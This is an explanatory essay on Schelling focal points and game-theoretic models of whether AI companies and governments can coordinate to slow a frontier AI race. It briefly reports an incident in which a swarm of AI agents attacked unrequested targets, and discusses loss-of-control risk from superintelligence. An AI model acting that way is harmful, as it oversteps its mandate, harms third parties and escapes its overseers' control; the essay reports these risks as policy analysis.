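# Focal points and coordination among AI developers and governments under security pressure

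## What a focal point is and who needs one in AI

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that separate parties each expect the others to choose because it stands out. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and limited war. In one of its puzzles, the reader has to meet somebody in New York City. The two have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is in the same position. More than half of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. They also had to guess the meeting time, and nearly all chose noon.

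Schelling called the sample unscientific and suspected that its location, New Haven, Connecticut, had influenced the answers. In an interview decades later with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, he gave a fuller explanation. Many of the respondents were students at Yale. Most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where all their trains arrived at Grand Central. Students who tried the puzzle in later years no longer had the experience that made the station obvious, and they "almost never" gave that answer.

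An option is salient if it stands out from the alternatives in a way that others will also notice. It doesn't have to be a good option. Grand Central may be a poor place to find a stranger, but it still works if both people think of it and expect each other to. It also helps if the option is unique. The puzzle grew out of a road trip on which Schelling and two college friends lost each other for a while in San Antonio. They then spent an afternoon thinking separately about where they would meet if it happened again in another city. The place had to exist in every city, be the only one of its kind there, and be somewhere any police officer could give directions to. Those conditions left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three friends chose the post office because they had arranged for their families to send letters there.

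A focal point can work even when the parties' interests differ. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists who dislike walking have to find each other with only a map. The one who lands farther from the obvious meeting place has the longer walk but cannot propose another. Schelling tried several games with this kind of conflict and found that the disadvantaged player quite often accepted the obvious option anyway, knowing that the other would expect it. This makes focal points relevant to rivals, who will rarely find a rule that suits them all equally.

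AI companies and governments may need a focal point even though they can talk to each other. Schelling told Steelman that bargainers who can say anything they like still have to arrive at a common expectation of where the bargaining will end, and a conspicuous option can supply one.

### Equilibrium and common knowledge

Game theorists describe the problem that a focal point solves as one of choosing among equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing its choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a couple, Liz and Robert, who are looking for each other in a department store with four floors. If both go to the same floor, neither has a reason to be anywhere else, so there are four equilibria, and nothing in the structure of the game favours one of them. Robert should go to the second floor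 only if he expects Liz to go there, which she will do only if she expects him to, and so on. A focal point gives both of them the same starting point for these expectations.

The regress would also end if the meeting place were common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that no one else knows. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late, they all know that the others know. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the announcement changes what they can expect of each other.

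Taken strictly, the definition of common knowledge requires more than human minds can manage. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) suggests that two or three levels of knowing, or a sufficiently confident belief at each level, may be enough in practice. Some people in the AI industry already think in these terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on ways of slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

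Schelling's respondents relied on common ground to choose Grand Central, since no one had announced it as the meeting place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. Two paediatricians who have never met, for example, can assume they share a good deal of medical knowledge. Researchers at competing AI companies are probably in a similar position, since they work on the same problems and use the same vocabulary. Officials in Washington and Beijing share less common ground, so an option that seems obvious to one side may not seem obvious to the other.

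Advocates have borrowed Schelling's term for AI policy. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a 2024 forum post, gives "Shut it all down" as the clearest example because laypeople can easily understand it. The slogan calls for an internationally coordinated halt to research on smarter-than-human systems. Being easy to understand is an advantage, but it meets only part of the definition, because a government can understand a proposal and still not expect any other government to adopt it.

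### Where a focal point can help

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to hold back a new model for three more months of safety testing. Each might do better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, an early release wins customers, and if the rival releases, releasing too avoids falling behind. Yet both companies would rather both wait than both release, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is for both to release, so there are no alternative equilibria for a focal point to help them choose between. Even if they agreed that three months was the natural testing period, and each was sure the other planned to wait, each would still have a reason to release early.

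Suppose instead that each company would rather test as long as the other tests, perhaps because its managers believe that an untested model could do damage that outweighs any gain in market share. It would release early only if it expected the other to do so. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The game has two equilibria: both companies test, or both release early. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

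Talk can help here. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through, because the partner's best reply is to hunt the stag too. A focal point can coordinate the hunters without an announcement. It can also give an announcement something definite to refer to. Two companies that both want to cooperate on "testing" could fail because one has in mind a month of internal checks and the other a full outside audit.

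A prisoner's dilemma can sometimes be changed so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium, which a focal point can then help the players settle on. Dafoe and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One player may be able to commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, or the same players may interact repeatedly with no fixed end, so that each can respond to a defection later. Whether AI developers and governments are in an assurance game to begin with depends on their payoffs and on how likely each thinks the others are to cooperate.

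### The parties

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. There are only a few. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the American ones, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds Meta and xAI, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, in its account of a White House meeting on AI safety. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

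A developer's main fear about the others is that they will overtake it during the months it spends on safety. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what joint action would require of developers. He proposes that each company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Such incidents are embarrassing for a company to report. Amodei's main example is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on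 targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The essay's largest request is for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November that Anthropic had delayed one of its own training runs, a small example of pacing by one company. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, addresses the narrower question of how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Rivals have some reason to be wary of such schemes when a competitor proposes them, because the rule a company proposes may happen to be the one that suits it best.

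The developers' own governments are the second group. A government may fear that its companies will release something dangerous or conceal an accident, but it also worries that restraint at home will help a rival abroad. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled a signing event for an order on the review of frontier models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune reports that he later signed the order without a ceremony. Developers have reason to fear rules that bind them but not their competitors.

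Joint action would require a government to use powers that no company has. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer to accept outside evaluators. He also thinks some agreements among companies to limit the pace of progress would be legally difficult without government support. A government would need staff who can judge test results, and companies would have to trust it with reports of their failures. A government that helped its companies slow down together would also have to accept the risk that foreign developers would not slow down.

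Rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, are the third group, and their fears concern national power. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei takes the same view in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Beijing would probably find that prospect alarming, and in general, measures that reassure one side are likely to alarm the other.

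People disagree about how much depends on this third group. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, though he grants that Amodei never states this. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The disagreement is about how long the safety work will take compared with how long the lead will last. If Lifland is right, a focal point that only American companies recognise will not be enough.

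Testing, reporting and slowing down would each be harder for rival governments than for companies in one country. The two states would have to agree on which tests count, tell each other about accidents that reveal what their systems can do, and find a way to verify a slowdown. They would not have to do all of this jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes coordination, such as a declaration of shared intent, from collaboration, such as the joint testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes carried out. A focal point belongs mainly to coordination, because each side could keep to the same limit in its own laboratories while sharing far fewer secrets than joint research would require.

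### Security pressure

Security pressure is the fear that a rival's gain, theft or deception will endanger one's own safety, together with the secrecy and haste that this fear causes. Schelling found the same problem in limited war. Both sides may benefit from limits but can hardly negotiate them, partly because each fears that offering to talk will make it look too eager. AI rivals can talk more freely than armies can, but they withhold the most important information. Strategic rivalry makes them less willing to share risk assessments, danger thresholds and vulnerabilities across borders, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). Each side then has to guess what the other has built and what it will do next. Wrong guesses are more serious here than in Schelling's example of two people trying to meet in New York. A government that slows down because it wrongly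 believes its rival has done so may face a stronger adversary and have no quick way to catch up. A government that wrongly assumes its rival is racing may miss an agreement that both wanted.

Security pressure is in one respect the natural setting for a focal point, since Schelling's puzzles were about people who could not talk at all. But his respondents knew that the person they were looking for also wanted to be found. Rivals under security pressure cannot be sure of that, and they have little time to find out once a crisis has begun.

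One response, recommended in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), is for governments, international institutions and companies to draft treaty frameworks before a crisis, with agreed red lines already in them. A red line is a stated limit on what AI systems may do or be used for, which the parties treat as unacceptable to cross. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* is more cautious. It treats uniform, binding global rules as unrealistic under present mistrust, but finds value in partial arrangements among willing parties because these reduce uncertainty about how others will respond. Both proposals depend on the unsettled question of whether a focal point prepared in calm conditions can sustain cooperation when the parties are afraid and each must decide whether the others still intend to keep to it.

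## When the AI race is a coordination problem

When two rivals each choose between holding back and racing, four payoffs determine whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game, where a focal point can help. By convention, R is what a side gets if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone.

| A side's own choice | The other holds back | The other races |
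|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. In an assurance game, each side prefers that both hold back over racing alone, but it would still rather both race than hold back alone. Much of the argument about the AI race is therefore about whether a side would want to race if it knew the other would hold back.

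### The belief threshold

Suppose a side thinks the other will hold back with probability p. On average, holding back gives it pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives it pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when p(R − T) is larger than (1 − p)(P − S). The two are equal at

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The belief threshold is the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which a side does best by cooperating too. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, it is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A side that thinks the other is 60% likely to cooperate will therefore race, even though each would get 4 if both cooperated and only 2 if both raced.

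The table changes one payoff at a time to show which payoffs move the threshold. The last two columns give the average payoff when the other side is equally likely to choose either action.

| Payoffs | Belief threshold | Hold back, at even odds | Race, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Same, but S = −4 | 6/7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Same, but S = 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
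| Same, but T = 5 | None | 2 | 3.5 |

S is the payoff for holding back while the other side races, and T is the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. With S = −4, being left behind is a disaster, and a side needs to be about 86% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. With S = 1, a side that holds back alone still keeps something, so even odds are enough. With T = 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a side would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

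The even-odds columns also show which option is risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-player coordination game, this is the better option for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to choose either one. Holding back is risk-dominant only when the belief threshold is below one half. In the original example, racing is risk-dominant, although both sides do better if both hold back. Two governments that know nothing of each other's intentions, and so assume even odds, would both race. A focal point would have to raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back from one half to above two thirds, or to above six sevenths where being left behind is a disaster.

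### The argument for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They begin by granting two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act above all to survive.

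They then argue that these assumptions make the race itself very dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A system strong enough to defeat the militaries of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it enough power over their own country to endanger its democracy. A state that takes these dangers into account should prefer not to build superintelligence as long as it believes its rival won't, which puts R above T.

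Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper produces a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff.) The belief threshold is then 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%, which explains why they think even far from perfect verification could support an agreement.

These numbers are only illustrative, and another example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A state concerned only with survival would go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China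 building superintelligence below 10%, so its belief threshold is 90%.

The difference between 11% and 90% comes mostly from S, the payoff for holding back alone. In the table, holding back alone is only slightly worse than a joint race. In the example, it is as bad as extinction, which fits better with the assumption that a state's worst outcome is to be at a rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman argue that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. This is true if T and S stay fixed, but a decisive military advantage also lowers S. They give good reasons to put R above T, but leave open how much trust the two states would need.

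### When a moratorium would be rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from a model of the race. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't rule out its winning. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. Winning after a pause carries no such risk. Four other quantities determine the result:

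- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage over the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and is measured against the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, describes how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

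These values determine which of four situations the states are in. Both pause if the cost of catastrophe is high enough, and both race if it is low enough. In between, they may be in a trust game, where both pausing and both racing are equilibria. If one state is well ahead, they may instead be in what the paper calls "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Two equally capable states are in a trust game only if C, the harm from catastrophe, lies between two limits. Here s is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner keeps control, W is the value of a safe win, and B is (1 − s)/σ. A state will match its rival's pause if C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1. It will pause even against a racing rival if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. A pause by both states can therefore be stable only if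 catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The model also implies a belief threshold, which varies widely within that range. At C = 2, a state must be about 79% sure that its rival will pause, compared with 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. So two governments could both be in a trust game and still need very different amounts of reassurance, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

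Reducing the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2, with W back at 1, lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can count on its sprint succeeding. A large capability gap can eliminate the trust game. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this happens once the leader would win more than about 79% of races in which both sides made the same choice. A long lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone, but it also gives the laggard more reason to race while the leader waits, and an agreed stopping point would not change the laggard's choice.

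Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but they argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The perceived value of winning may have risen too. President Trump's refusal in May 2026 to get in the way of the American lead suggests that he still values winning highly.

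### The argument for a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who write about AI take the opposite view. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes one of the best known, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would.

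In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first released in December 2025, Dasdan (2026) compares AI development with overgrazed commons, bank runs and other cases in which individually sensible choices hurt everyone. Dasdan argues that frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions of a prisoner's dilemma, in that each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If the others hold back, racing could win the whole market or a decisive strategic lead. If they race, holding back could bankrupt a company or leave a state vulnerable.

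Dasdan describes these arguments as informal and does not claim to have established either condition in general. There is also some tension between them. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner should prefer joint restraint because the catastrophic risk is large enough to outweigh winner-takes-all gains. But a lone racer would face catastrophic risk too, so a risk that large is also a reason not to race alone. The race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is of intermediate size, or if a joint race is much more dangerous than a lone one. Dasdan acknowledges that if no actor gains by being the only one to abandon restraint, the problem becomes one of assurance, and cites a 2025 formal model in which either game can arise.

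### A game that changes type

That model comes from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of building AGI first. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.

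| Outcome for a country | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| R, both at baseline | ½A + ½B |
| T, accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| P, both accelerate | ½A + ½B − c |
| S, at baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

Accelerating alone improves a country's expected prize by (½ − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which is a type of coordination game. With these payoffs, the belief threshold p* equals the gain divided by c. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, so that the gain is 2. At c = 1, each country races whatever it believes the other will do. At c = 3 the threshold is two thirds, and at c = 8 it is one quarter. Holding back becomes risk-dominant once c is more than twice the gain.

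Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. If cautious development brings countries higher returns from ordinary AI progress before AGI than acceleration does, cooperation can be stable even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is easier to sustain the longer AGI is likely to take, so believing that AGI is close removes one of the reasons to cooperate.

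Other models also link the type of game to the size of the risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other. Adding sudden breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding a growing existential risk could make cooperation possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed rate. Racing is the only equilibrium they find when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, and in between both are. Pacing can be in the companies' interest even though the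 only harm they count is their own lost profits.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a simple laboratory game. Companies that always develop unsafely run a risk of losing everything they have earned. If the companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, joint unsafe development is the only equilibrium when that risk is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92% there are two equilibria, and above 92% only joint safety remains. These percentages depend heavily on the prizes in the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same kind of race, gives payoffs per round of 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2.0 if both are unsafe, 1.0 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Being safe lowers a company's payoff in every round, so only a large risk can make it worthwhile. The risk also falls only on the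 company that takes it, whereas most concern about superintelligence is about a risk that everyone shares.

### How large the risk is and who believes in it

Whether the race is a coordination problem therefore depends on an empirical question: how likely and how bad would losing control be, compared with the value of winning? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a quick way to calculate the threshold. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post is a response to the blogger Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence would require a probability well above 50%. That would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

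The post also points out that how bad it is to lose to a rival does not affect whether the race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear of losing still matters, because it raises the belief threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post's payoffs then give a threshold of 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% if losing is five times as bad. Both are assurance games, but racing is risk-dominant only in the second. Aschenbrenner's and Ash's worries about being beaten are better understood as reasons for a high threshold than as proof of a prisoner's dilemma.

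In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone once a winner-takes-all race is under way. The harm lowers every player's payoff whether that player deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two choices. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which rational players deploy even though the expected result is a loss, and a larger catastrophe widens this region.

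The same cancellation occurs in Abraham and colleagues' model, despite the apparent contradiction. A country that is certain its rival will accelerate compares only P and S, and c appears in both. The models differ mainly in what each side expects its rival to do. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, while the RAND model leaves it open. Tan also assumes that waiting does nothing to protect a player from the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues allow a paused state some chance of winning safely, which is why a high enough cost can make pausing worthwhile even against a racer. If Tan's description fits, more alarming evidence about AI will not slow the race unless it also changes what each side expects the other to do. Tan's remedies change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or sharing the winner's prize.

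Public statements give some idea of what leaders believe about the risk. According to the forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. These statements may not be sincere, and even sincere ones don't show how much a leader values winning the race. A commenter on the post observed that an individual decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make racing worth far more to that person than to their company or country. Dasdan doubts that actors really let catastrophic risk guide their decisions, and if they don't, its true size has no effect on the game they are playing.

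Both sides also have to take the risk seriously. Dasdan gives an example in which both players get 3 from joint restraint and 1 from a joint race. The cautious player would get 2 by racing alone, so it prefers to match restraint. The other would get 4, so it races regardless. The cautious player expects this and races too, which makes a joint race the only equilibrium. A government that fears losing control therefore gains little from a focal point if its rival does not share the fear.

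Mistaken beliefs can produce the same outcome. Suppose each player would get only 2 by racing alone but, unable to observe the other's payoffs, is convinced that the other would get 4. Each expects the other to race and races in response, although both would have kept to an agreement. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries perceive the risks and benefits identically, and they list differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

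### More than two players

Adding players usually makes restraint harder. Dasdan traces one reason to Schelling's later work on games with many players. If racing brings a player a fixed private gain and causes a fixed amount of harm that everyone shares, each player's share of the harm shrinks as the group grows, while the gain stays the same. A game in which two companies would hold back can therefore become a prisoner's dilemma when there are ten. This applies less to a catastrophe that would destroy every company, because each would bear the whole loss regardless of the number of players.

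Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. Suppose a company needs to be two thirds sure that all its rivals will hold back, because a single racer would leave it with S. If its rivals act independently, it needs about 82% confidence in each when there are two. Among six companies, the number that signed the voluntary accord with President Trump, it needs about 92% confidence in each of the other five. However, companies that respond to the same visible rule may not act independently. If they would either all hold back or all race, two thirds confidence that they will hold back would be enough. Larger groups therefore have more to gain from a focal point, provided that the game is still an assurance game.

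Dasdan notes that with several players, a joint race and a joint pause need not be the only equilibria, even if no one gains by being the first to leave the pause. Some players may hold back while others race. For example, four companies might keep to a testing rule while two ignore it, as long as the four lose less from the others' head start than they would from dropping the rule.

New developers may also join the race after an agreement is in place. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models a changing group of companies and states in which new entrants appear at random and audits catch cheating four times out of five. Young concludes that cooperation can last if sharing safety knowledge becomes more valuable as more developers take part, if verification is affordable, and if punishment is severe enough. However, the proof relies on a theorem that requires everyone to observe cheating perfectly,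 so it does not show that cooperation would last under the model's imperfect audits.

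## What makes one option stand out

Companies that respond to the same rule need less trust in each other than companies that decide independently, but first they all have to pick out the same rule. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a survey of experiments, distinguishes two kinds of cue that can help. Payoff-based focal points stand out because of what the parties would receive, as an equal split does, and label-based ones stand out because of their name, position or history. Labels give cleaner evidence that people are trying to coordinate. People who split money equally may just like equality, but few people care whether they choose X or Y, so if they converge on X they were probably looking for a way to match.

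### Four accounts of how people converge

An option has primary salience for a person if it is the first to come to mind. Two people who grew up in the same town might both name it when asked for a town, and so match without thinking about each other. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) examined whether people who want to match do anything more than this. They asked two groups the same questions. One group simply gave an answer, while they paid the other for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The groups answered some questions differently. For example, people who merely pick a number may well choose a favourite, but people trying to match tend to choose 1.

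According to the theory of Schelling salience, a person who wants to match a partner's choice looks for a rule that would single out one option if the partner used it too. When the options are positive whole numbers, "choose the smallest" leads everyone to 1, whereas "choose your favourite" leads people with different favourites to different numbers.

In level-k reasoning, a naive level-0 player picks without considering anyone else. A level-1 player makes the best reply to that pick, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?", then works out the best rule for the pair and follows it.

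A small example shows how the four accounts differ. Two people each see the same three buttons, shuffled separately for each person. Two are red and look identical, and the third is blue. If both people press the same button, each wins £10 for a red one or £9 for the blue one. Otherwise they win nothing.

A level-1 player expects the partner to press at random. Every button then has a one-in-three chance of matching, so the player presses red, which is worth slightly more on average (£3.33 against £3). A level-2 player expects this and also presses red. But neither can tell the red buttons apart, so two such players match only half the time and win £5 on average. A team reasoner sees that both players would get £9 for certain if both pressed blue. Schelling salience also favours blue, because it is the odd one out. If blue paid only £4, the pair would do better on average by pressing red,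 so a team reasoner would choose red. Schelling salience would still favour blue, because it is only about matching.

| Account | Blue pays £9 | Blue pays £4 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary salience | Whichever button catches the eye | Whichever button catches the eye |
| Level-k reasoning | Red | Red |
| Schelling salience | Blue | Blue |
| Team reasoning | Blue | Red |

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden studied games with a similar structure in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017). Players were more likely to reason as a team when the best option for the pair also gave them more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They were less likely to when both would earn more by matching on another option, as in the button game with blue at £9.

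Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) compared the accounts in another way. They asked participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham to answer multiple-choice questions by picking an option, guessing what a partner would choose, or trying to coordinate with a partner. If matching is only a best reply to someone's naive pick, people should coordinate about as well as they guess. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the average scores on an index where 1 means that people match no more often than by chance.

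| Location | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

With five options, a score of 2.18 means two randomly chosen people match 44% of the time. In Amsterdam, people who tried to coordinate did much better than people who guessed, which level-k reasoning alone does not explain well. In Nottingham, guessing produced most of the improvement. In their survey, Isoni and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning don't appear to exclude each other and that people may use different ones in different games. An AI company therefore can't assume that its rivals reason as it does. Its best candidate for a focal point is an option that comes to mind easily and is the only one of its kind.

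### When the obvious option favours one side

In the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, both partners earned the same from a match. Rivals usually have at least a slight preference for different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much a slight preference matters. In one scenario, from the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, a person imagines trying to match with a University of Chicago student by going to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each player receives $100 for a match at either place. In the other, one player receives $110 for a match at the Sears Tower, the other receives $110 for a match at the AT&T Building, and the less favoured player still receives $100.

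They also ran a game for real money, with options called X and Y. When matching on either option paid both players $5, most chose X. In the unequal versions, one player earned more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y. Isoni and colleagues give the results in their survey.

| Payoffs from a match | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
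| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make people do worse than chance, since two players tossing coins would match half the time. At ten cents, players failed to match because both sides tended to give way, with those who stood to gain more from X choosing it less often than those who stood to gain more from Y. At $1 and $5, they failed because most players on both sides held out for their own larger payoff. The paper suggests that level-k reasoning could explain this pattern.

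Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, found a larger role for focal points by making the game look like bargaining. Two players see a grid with each player's base and some discs worth money. Each player privately claims discs. If they claim no disc in common, both keep what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. The simplest games have two discs, one near each base, so the cue is closeness. In the comparison games, neither disc is closer to either player.

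The next table shows the share of the available money that players would win on average, again from the survey.

| Values of the two discs | Without the closeness cue | With the cue | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% | 37.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% | 16.2 |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% | 5.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% | 1.9 |

Closeness helped significantly at 6 to 5 and at 8 to 3, but not at 10 to 1. It also affected who got more, since players often accepted the less valuable disc because it was nearer. One likely reason closeness still worked under a conflict in which the label X failed is that closeness suggests who should have what. A rule that makes each government responsible for the data centres on its own territory would have the same advantage.

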